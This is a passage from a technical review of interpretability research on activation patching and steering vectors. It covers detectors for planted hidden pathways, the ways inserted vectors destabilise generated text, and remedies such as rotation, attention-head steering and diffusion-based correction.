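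The detector needs no record of the planted pathways. For the three kinds in which single units leave their natural range, it scored between 0.82 and 1.00 across both tasks and all four models. The results for the pronoun task were:

| Model | Distance to nearest natural state, unit-visible pathways | Clamping, unit-visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection then clamping, in-range pathways |
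|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The high scores in the third column partly result from the test's design. A silent unit has a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping it to that range switches it off. Liu and Chen identified wrong-mechanism successes in almost the same way. They describe all three unit-visible kinds as sanity checks and the in-range kind as the informative case.

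An example from Grant and colleagues shows why range limits miss some pathways. Let y = h1 − h2 + 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4, and suppose h1 and h2 are equal on every natural input. The states (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1, −1) give y = 1 and y = −1. Copying only h2 from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes y to −1. An experimenter might have predicted this sign change, but it comes from h1 and h2, which always cancel in ordinary runs. Clamping each coordinate to its natural range doesn't prevent this, because all four values are already within range.

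The combination h1 = 1, h2 = 3 reveals the patch. Moving the state to the nearest point with h1 = h2 gives (2, 2, 1, 1), and y returns to 1. Liu and Chen's more elaborate detector applies this idea to each later layer, projecting its activity onto a surface fitted to similar natural activity before clamping it. On in-range pathways, the detector reached 0.73 to 0.85 in the two Pythia models and 0.85 on subject–verb agreement in Qwen. It was close to chance on pronouns in Qwen and GPT-2 small.

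Self-repair complicates both versions of the detector, because later layers may compensate for the clamping. Individual results also varied with the hardware. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many experiments.

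### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Methods that search for an effective direction are especially likely to find planted pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models and measured the share of successes in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision. On the pronoun task, this share was 81–100% for the unit-visible pathways in every model. A researcher would have seen a high success rate and could have wrongly concluded that the direction showed how the model represents gender.

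The share was lower for subject–verb agreement, which the models represent more strongly. It was 0.2–7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen. Even a direction learned on the unmodified model could activate the pathways if the experimenter applied it too strongly. When Liu and Chen scaled these swaps by factors from 0.2 to 4, the pathways accounted for 39–63% of the pronoun successes in the Pythia models.

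They also ran a controlled version of Makelov and colleagues' test, excluding the directions that carried most of the natural signal. DAS still succeeded on 12–26% of pronoun examples in GPT-2 small with unit-visible pathways, and each success depended mainly on a planted pathway.

A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2 small, the only model where it was tried. With unit-visible pathways, it cut the share of successful pronoun interventions that relied on a pathway from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when DAS could not use the natural directions, because it can steer the search towards the natural mechanism only if the search can find it. In that case, fewer interventions succeeded, and at least 92% of those that did still relied on a pathway.

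### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen designed the pathways to be easy to activate and to affect the answer, so the figures show what happens when such pathways exist, but not how common they are in ordinary models.

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the unmodified models, and added the IOI task for three of them. They counted a success as dependent on abnormal activity if clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For full patches, differences of means, DAS directions and DAS directions mixed with random ones, at most 0.8% of successes were dependent in any combination of model and task. For differences of means, the figure was at most 0.2%, even though they had added some of these vectors at up to five times their natural strength. In Qwen, no successes from any of the four types of patch were dependent on abnormal activity.

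Results for the restricted version of DAS differed between models. In the larger Pythia model, it succeeded 2,232 times when Liu and Chen excluded only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction, and clamping flagged none of these successes as dependent on abnormal activity. It also flagged none when they excluded the main four or 32 directions instead. In Qwen, when they excluded one main direction, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns did depend on abnormal activity. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token, where full patches and differences of means produced none. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

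A low rate is reassuring only if the test can detect the problem. Liu and Chen checked this by applying the same threshold to known wrong-mechanism successes in the altered models. It caught 80–94% of those from unit-visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those from in-range ones. The result for unmodified models is therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom change an answer by pushing single neurons outside their natural range, but it provides almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

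The test also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models only every second layer. It would miss a pathway through attention. The natural ranges came from the same kinds of template sentences as the interventions, so broader text might change what counts as abnormal.

Liu and Chen intervened at one location at a time, while tests of whole circuits overwrite everything outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that these large replacements can disturb the context in which the circuit operates. As a result, the usual score sometimes ranks a circuit above another of the same size that matches the model's behaviour better. This happened even with ordinary resampled activations, so taking every replacement value from a real run does not solve the problem.

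### Controlling behaviour and describing the mechanism

Grant and colleagues distinguish between finding a pathway that can produce a behavior and finding the one the model normally uses to produce it. In their four-coordinate network, adding v to either B state produces the answer "A". Both cases support the claim that v can control the network's answer, and the silent unit is part of how that control works. But if the first case is used to claim that v reproduces what happens on natural A inputs, the claim is false.

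Liu and Chen apply the same distinction to their detector, which they designed for claims about the natural mechanism. They accept that abnormal activity may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a subspace is sufficient to control behaviour. For example, a developer who uses a steering vector to make a model answer in French does not need the vector to work through the same mechanism as a French prompt. But the developer does need it to keep working in new conversations, and dormant changes could prevent that. With c = 1, adding v to the first B state no longer gives "A".

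## How inserted vectors destabilise generated text

Most of the experiments so far scored a single next-token prediction. To write a paragraph, a model makes hundreds of predictions, each of which depends on the tokens already produced. A vector that makes the right answer more likely on one prediction can still turn the paragraph into repetition or nonsense. This is partly due to how a transformer normalises its hidden states, what its attention heads store, and how its output becomes its next input.

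### Normalisation shrinks everything else

In most current language models, each attention layer and MLP reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

norm(h) = g × h × √d / ‖h‖

where d is the number of dimensions and g contains one learned scaling factor per dimension. Dividing by ‖h‖ gives every state the same length before g applies. A large inserted vector takes up most of that fixed length, so everything else in the state has to shrink.

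Suppose the ordinary state has length 10 and the experimenter adds a vector at right angles to it.

| Length of added vector | Length of new state | Size of ordinary content after normalisation | Angle by which a later update of length 2 turns the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 11.3° |
| 5 | 11.2 | 89% | 10.1° |
| 10 | 14.1 | 71% | 8.0° |
| 20 | 22.4 | 45% | 5.1° |
| 40 | 41.2 | 24% | 2.8° |

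The last row corresponds to the injections of Rubin and colleagues, which were four times as long as a typical state. If the experimenter adds a vector of this length that favours neither name just before the final normalisation, a logit difference of 3.5 between "Mary" and "John" falls to 0.85, so "Mary" goes from 33 times as probable as "John" to 2.3 times.

The last column shows why later layers have difficulty correcting the damage. Their input is the normalised copy of the state, so their outputs do not grow when the state does. An update of ordinary size therefore has much less effect on a state that has become four times as long.

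These figures follow from the formula, but the effect in a real model can be smaller or larger. The scaling factors in g may suppress or amplify the added direction. A vector that points the same way as the state only lengthens it, and the next normalisation removes that change.

### The cache and the feedback loop

At each position, an attention head computes a key and a value from the normalised state. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that position, and the value is the information they receive from it. Models cache both to avoid recomputing them for the whole text at every step.

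If the experimenter alters a state after layer 10, the layers above compute their keys and values from the altered state. These stay in the cache, so later tokens still attend to them after the intervention has ended. This is how the vector in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment could affect an answer the model gave after they had removed it. A vector added after the final layer does not change the cache, because no attention layer follows. It can influence later text only by changing which token the model outputs.

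Suppose steering gives every prediction a 1% chance of producing an out-of-place token. A test of one prediction will usually look fine, but over 200 tokens the chance of at least one such token is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. This assumes the risk stays at 1%. It may rise after the first odd token, because each token becomes input to the next step and the model is then continuing a text that already contains a mistake.

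Steering at every step also sustains the disturbance. After a single insertion, the model computes the states of new tokens as usual, and the altered keys and values become a smaller part of the growing cache. With repeated steering, every new position adds more altered keys and values. A vector that favours a certain word also raises that word's score at each step, and every repetition gives induction heads another example to copy. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model steered towards scientific testing methods wrote "the determination of the method for" over and over.

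The architecture makes all of these effects possible, but it does not determine how strong a vector must be before the text breaks.

### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions of activation space where small changes to a hidden state barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes sharply. The regions became more distinct with training and model size, and similar prompts tended to fall in the same region.

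This would give a dose-response curve that is flat at first and then steep. Two results described earlier have that shape. Gemma's code-block marks disappeared within a narrow range of steering strengths, and Lindsey's random vectors had an effect only at high strength. Neither experiment tested for region boundaries, so other explanations remain possible.

Alternatively, the threshold may come from the way the model picks tokens. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, steered UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, towards a low camera position. After the words "The shot was taken from", the probability of "below" rose from 3.7% to 12.8%, and the probability of "above" fell from 21.1% to 4.7%. The most likely next token was still a function word at every strength, so a model that always outputs its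 most likely token would have shown none of this change in its text.

Stable regions also protect a long text less than they protect a single prediction. Suppose most states lie 3 units from the nearest boundary in the direction of the steering vector, but one state in fifty lies only 1 unit away. A steering strength of 2 then crosses a boundary about twice per hundred tokens, and the feedback loop can carry each of those changes into the rest of the text.

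### How much steering text can take

Zeng and colleagues measured this decline in three models that use the same weights for text and images. Their vectors were differences of means for eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, each scaled to length 1. They added a vector at several consecutive layers, both to the subject phrase in the prompt and to every generated token (at most 96). Another language model, which was not given the prompt or the strength of the added vector, rated the fluency of each text from 0 to 2. The table gives the settings for the middle layers, which are numbered from zero.

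| Model | Layers steered | Largest strength for text | 0.4 of that range | Largest strength for images, with image-derived vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR, 8B | 16–19 of 36 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Emu3.5, 34B | 28–35 of 64 | 25 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Liquid, 7B | 12–15 of 28 | 25 | 10 | 0.5 |

Averaged over models and concepts, the intended concept appeared most often when steering strength was at 0.4 of its range. Fluency there was still about three quarters of its unsteered level. At higher strengths, fluency collapsed and the concept appeared less often.

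The value of 0.4 is not a general safety limit. Zeng and colleagues chose each range so that its largest one or two strengths produced broken output, so the scale depends on where the output breaks down. They tested only five strengths in each direction, and the next one after 0.4 was 0.6. They also steered several layers in a row, so a strength of 40 at each of four layers can add up to a total of 160 if the vectors point the same way.

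Image quality declined more gradually, and at 0.6 of the range it was still about 90% of the unsteered level. But the absolute strengths were far smaller for images than for text, and normalisation explains this only in part. In Emu3.5, text states are about 19 times as long as image states, close to the ratio of the largest strengths (25 / 1.5 ≈ 17). In UniAR, the two kinds of state have nearly the same length, yet text tolerated ten times the strength.

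Strange text can also be the intended effect of a vector. When Zeng and colleagues steered UniAR's writing with a vector for low image resolution, the model wrote shorter and vaguer descriptions. In one, it used 36 words instead of 65, mentioned a blurry view and expressed confusion about what was going on. With random vectors and other directions of the same size, the descriptions stayed at 57 to 73 words. Without that comparison, readers could easily mistake the change for general damage.

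### Damage that standard scores miss

A person or another model has to read a text to rate its fluency. Many steering studies have relied on scores that are easier to obtain, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with ratings of coherence.

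Researchers steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "passionate". They added difference-of-means vectors to the residual stream at every token of the response. In Qwen they used layer 16 for "hallucinating" and layer 20 for the other five personas, and in Llama they used layer 16 for all six. GPT-4.1-mini rated the coherence of 200 responses per setting on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged five runs.

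Coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when the inserted vector amplified a persona than when it suppressed one. The other scores followed this pattern only loosely.

| Measurement | Result under steering | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except "hallucinating", even where coherence had collapsed | Errors that build up over a long answer |
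| Perplexity | In Qwen, worsened about equally in both directions; in Llama, roughly followed the loss of coherence | Predictable repetition |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | Fell modestly, and only after coherence had fallen | Nonsense that still meets the instruction |
| Coherence rating | Fell first | Anything the judging model overlooks |

MMLU probably stays high because choosing an answer takes very few tokens, so the feedback loop has no time to develop. An unrelated task that requires a long response, such as a word problem with written working, is a better test of steering.

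Perplexity fails in a different way, by giving repetitive text a good score. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If each token of ordinary prose has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If a phrase is repeated so often that each token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1, and the lower score looks like an improvement. Counting the different word sequences in the text would detect the repetition, but it would not detect nonsense that keeps changing.

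Izawa and colleagues computed the perplexity of the steered text with the unsteered model. This is better than using the steered model, which may assign high probability to its own odd output.

The judge in this study rated coherence on whether a response was clear and free of hallucination, so a successful "hallucinating" persona should lose points even if every sentence is fluent. This definition of coherence may also explain part of the asymmetry between amplifying and suppressing that persona, though Izawa and colleagues found the same pattern for all six personas.

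### Do natural activations derail generation too?

A resampled activation has an ordinary length, so normalisation should not make the rest of the state negligible. It can still conflict with the surrounding text. At the patched position, layers below the patch hold keys and values from the current run, while layers above it compute their keys and values from another run's state.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, inserted each natural state once and then let the model write up to 400 tokens. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on school-level word problems from GSM8K, a standard arithmetic dataset. The model was right 84.6% of the time when asked to reason step by step and 8.7% when asked for the answer alone. The researchers copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last position of the answer-only prompt,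 at the same layer, and repeated this for different tokens and layers. The table groups the outputs by the part of the reasoning the state came from.

| Output after the patch | State from first quarter of reasoning | State from last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or equations | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| Short answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% |
| Text without an answer | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Nothing | 6.3% | 11.0% |
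| Noise, such as symbols or repeated tokens | 3.7% | 3.4% |

Garbled text was uncommon, and empty output was two to three times as frequent. Many patches did not lead to the right answer, but for 99.5% of the questions at least one did. That figure is high partly because the researchers tried every reasoning token at about half of the layers.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took the patches that had worked and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of the patches still gave the right answer. The length was unchanged, so the direction of the state must matter. Some of the remaining successes may come from questions that the model can solve once anything disrupts its tendency to answer immediately.

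Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used natural states from other runs of the same prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. Akarlar copied the newest token's hidden state between a correct run and a false one just after they diverged, running 24 trials per layer.

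| Direction of the patch | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| False state into correct run: answer becomes false | 87.5% (layer 20) | 68.5% |
| Correct state into false run: answer becomes correct | 33.3% (layer 24) | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that false answers act like a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. A simpler explanation is that these prompts usually lead to false answers anyway. When the model completed them again without a patch, it was right only 10.4% of the time. The control patches all tested the correcting direction. None copied a state from one correct run into another, so it is unclear how many of the correct runs went wrong because the inserted state was false.

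Akarlar also reports that the correct and false runs have identical output distributions before the first token and different ones afterwards. The architecture guarantees the first result, because the same prompt always gives the same distribution. Once the runs have produced different tokens, their inputs differ, so we would expect their next distributions to differ too.

Between 12.5% and 25% of the correction attempts at the layers Akarlar singles out produced neither a correct nor a false answer. Akarlar describes these outputs as incoherent or off-topic, but the classification searches for expected phrases, so a fluent answer in unexpected words could be counted among them. A natural activation can evidently redirect a whole answer, but there is little sign here that it often makes the text incoherent.

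### Inserting less

The easiest way to limit the damage is to insert the vector once, or at a few positions. The model then computes all later states itself, although it still reads the altered entries in the cache. One insertion can be enough to change a long answer. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiment, inserting states from a single relative position and layer, early in the reasoning, led the model to the right answer on as many as 80% of the questions when it was allowed to write a long enough response. The researchers chose that location using the same questions, so the figure would probably be lower on new ones.

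The drawback is that a weak effect may fade. Akarlar tested this by patching correct states into false runs at layer 20 over one to four consecutive steps. The correction rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that some changes require repeated intervention. The evidence is weak, because the same single-step patch had a correction rate of 29.2% in another part of the study and 33.3% in a third.

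Capping the vector's strength limits how much normalisation shrinks the ordinary content of the state. In the earlier example, limiting the vector to half the length of the state keeps the ordinary content at 89% of its size or more. But the capped vector may be too weak to produce the behaviour. Izawa and colleagues mention methods that adjust the strength to the context or the current token, which avoids applying the same strength where no change is needed. A small change is more likely to leave the text readable, but it may still produce a state that the model would not compute on its own.

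An experimenter can use the one-coordinate edit described earlier to set the state's projection onto the steering direction to a target value, instead of adding a fixed amount. This stops the shift from accumulating over several layers, and a target taken from natural prompts keeps the coordinate within its usual range. However, the edit erases any information the coordinate carried, and the full state may still be unusual because the model may not have encountered the new value in combination with the other coordinates.

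### Keeping the length fixed

Another remedy is to rescale the steered state to its original length. Adding (0, 20) to (10, 0) gives (10, 20), which has length 22.4. Rescaling this to length 10 gives (4.5, 8.9), so the ordinary content still shrinks to 45%. Normalisation removes the difference in length, so the next component receives exactly the same input as it would without the rescaling.

Rescaling lets later layers change the state's direction more. They add their outputs to a state of length 10 instead of 22.4, so an update of length 2 turns it by 11.3° instead of 5.1°. This gives the model a better chance of correcting the direction, but also of undoing the steering.

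Rotating the state has the same effect as adding a vector and then rescaling, but the size of the change is set by an angle instead of a strength. A 30° rotation keeps 87% of the ordinary content in its original direction, and a 60° rotation keeps 50%. Izawa and colleagues cite angular steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), a method of this kind, as reducing the harm to perplexity. Coherence ratings would be stronger evidence, because perplexity misses some problems in generated text.

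An inserted vector can have a natural length and still put the model in an unnatural state. Mehrafarin and colleagues' random vectors had exactly the right length, but inserting them eliminated about four fifths of the successes.

### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream amplifies noise unrelated to the persona, because the stream mixes information from all earlier components. They looked for where the persona first appears. Persona directions changed abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and three heads in that layer contributed most of the change for every persona.

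They then steered only those heads and compared the result with steering at broader sites. The score below is the average persona rating each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or higher.

| Where the vector goes | "Humorous", Qwen | "Hallucinating", Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
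| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |

Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, counting both amplification and suppression. The Llama exceptions all involved amplifying the "evil", "sycophantic" or "hallucinating" personas. In these cases, steering the residual stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did.

The results support the choice of heads more strongly than the explanation for why those heads work better. Izawa and colleagues did not isolate the supposed noise, and the heads could work better for another reason, such as writing in a direction that later layers handle well. Finding the heads takes extra analysis for each model. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, similar heads appeared in several layers instead of one. Izawa and colleagues measured an improvement in the coherence of the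 text, which does not establish that the steered states are natural.

### Pulling the state back with a diffusion model

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion residual-stream activations from ordinary web text. The network receives a real activation mixed with random noise and learns to predict how to remove the noise. In doing so, it learns which activations are typical.

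To correct a steered state, they:

1. add the steering vector as usual
2. rescale each coordinate by its ordinary mean and spread, then mix the result with an equal weight of random noise
3. remove the noise in 20 steps, each of which moves the state towards more typical activations
4. undo the rescaling and let the later layers continue.

A one-dimensional example shows why this can keep the meaning of the steering while removing the excess. Suppose natural states are always −1 or 1, and steering adds 3 to a state of −1, giving an unnatural state of 2. Mixing this half and half with a noise value of 0 gives 1. A natural state of 1 would need a noise value of 1 to produce the same mixture, while a natural state of −1 would need a noise value of 3, which is about 55 times less likely. The network therefore moves the state to 1, the natural value on the side towards which the steering pushed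 it.

The correction improved the trade-off between concept and fluency in three settings:

| Steering method | Model and test | Example settings with similar fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder directions | Llama 3.1 8B base, 500 directions | Strength 0.8 without correction, 0.87 with it (fluency 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2) |
| Persona vectors | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, three personas | Strength 2 without, 3 with (34 out of 100, "evil" persona) |
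| Difference of means for positive sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B base, 1,000 text openings | Strength 1.2 without, 1.6 with (average negative log-probability 2.6) |

The strengths for personas multiply the raw persona vector, while the others are relative to the average length of a state. A higher strength is not a benefit by itself, since the correction undoes part of the steering. More importantly, the steered texts expressed the concept more clearly at the same level of fluency. But several of the example settings had low fluency even with the correction. The "evil" responses, which scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, contained broken sentences with or without the correction.

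In tests on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average state. By the earlier calculation, a vector at least that long and at right angles to the state cuts the ordinary content to 71% or less. Diffusion models trained with more computing power also gave better steering.

Luo and colleagues tested how realistic their diffusion model's activations were by generating 50,000 of them from pure noise. They compared these with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets differ in average and spread. Their largest network for the 1B model scored 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. For the 8B model, the diffusion model was closer to the autoencoder, scoring 5.93 against 6.91, while real activations scored 2.60. These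 distances were measured on new samples, not corrected steered states, so they are only indirect evidence that the correction restores a natural state.

The correction also changes activations that don't need correcting. Applying it to ordinary activations raised the 8B base model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder. On the instruction-tuned version, which was not used to train the diffusion model, the increase was 0.086.

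Correcting states with a diffusion model also takes a lot of compute. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one high-end graphics processor. The diffusion model for Llama 3.1 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, and correcting each state takes about 20 passes through it, which is roughly eight times the arithmetic of the language model's own pass for the same token.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each token separately, covers mainly one layer and does not see the original state while it removes the noise. It can therefore return an activation that is typical of web text but wrong for the sentence. In the one-dimensional example, −1 and 1 both end up at 1 after steering, even if later layers depended on the difference between them. Liu and Chen also found that successes from planted pathways often lay closer to natural states than genuine successes did, so a corrected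 state can still reach a hidden pathway.
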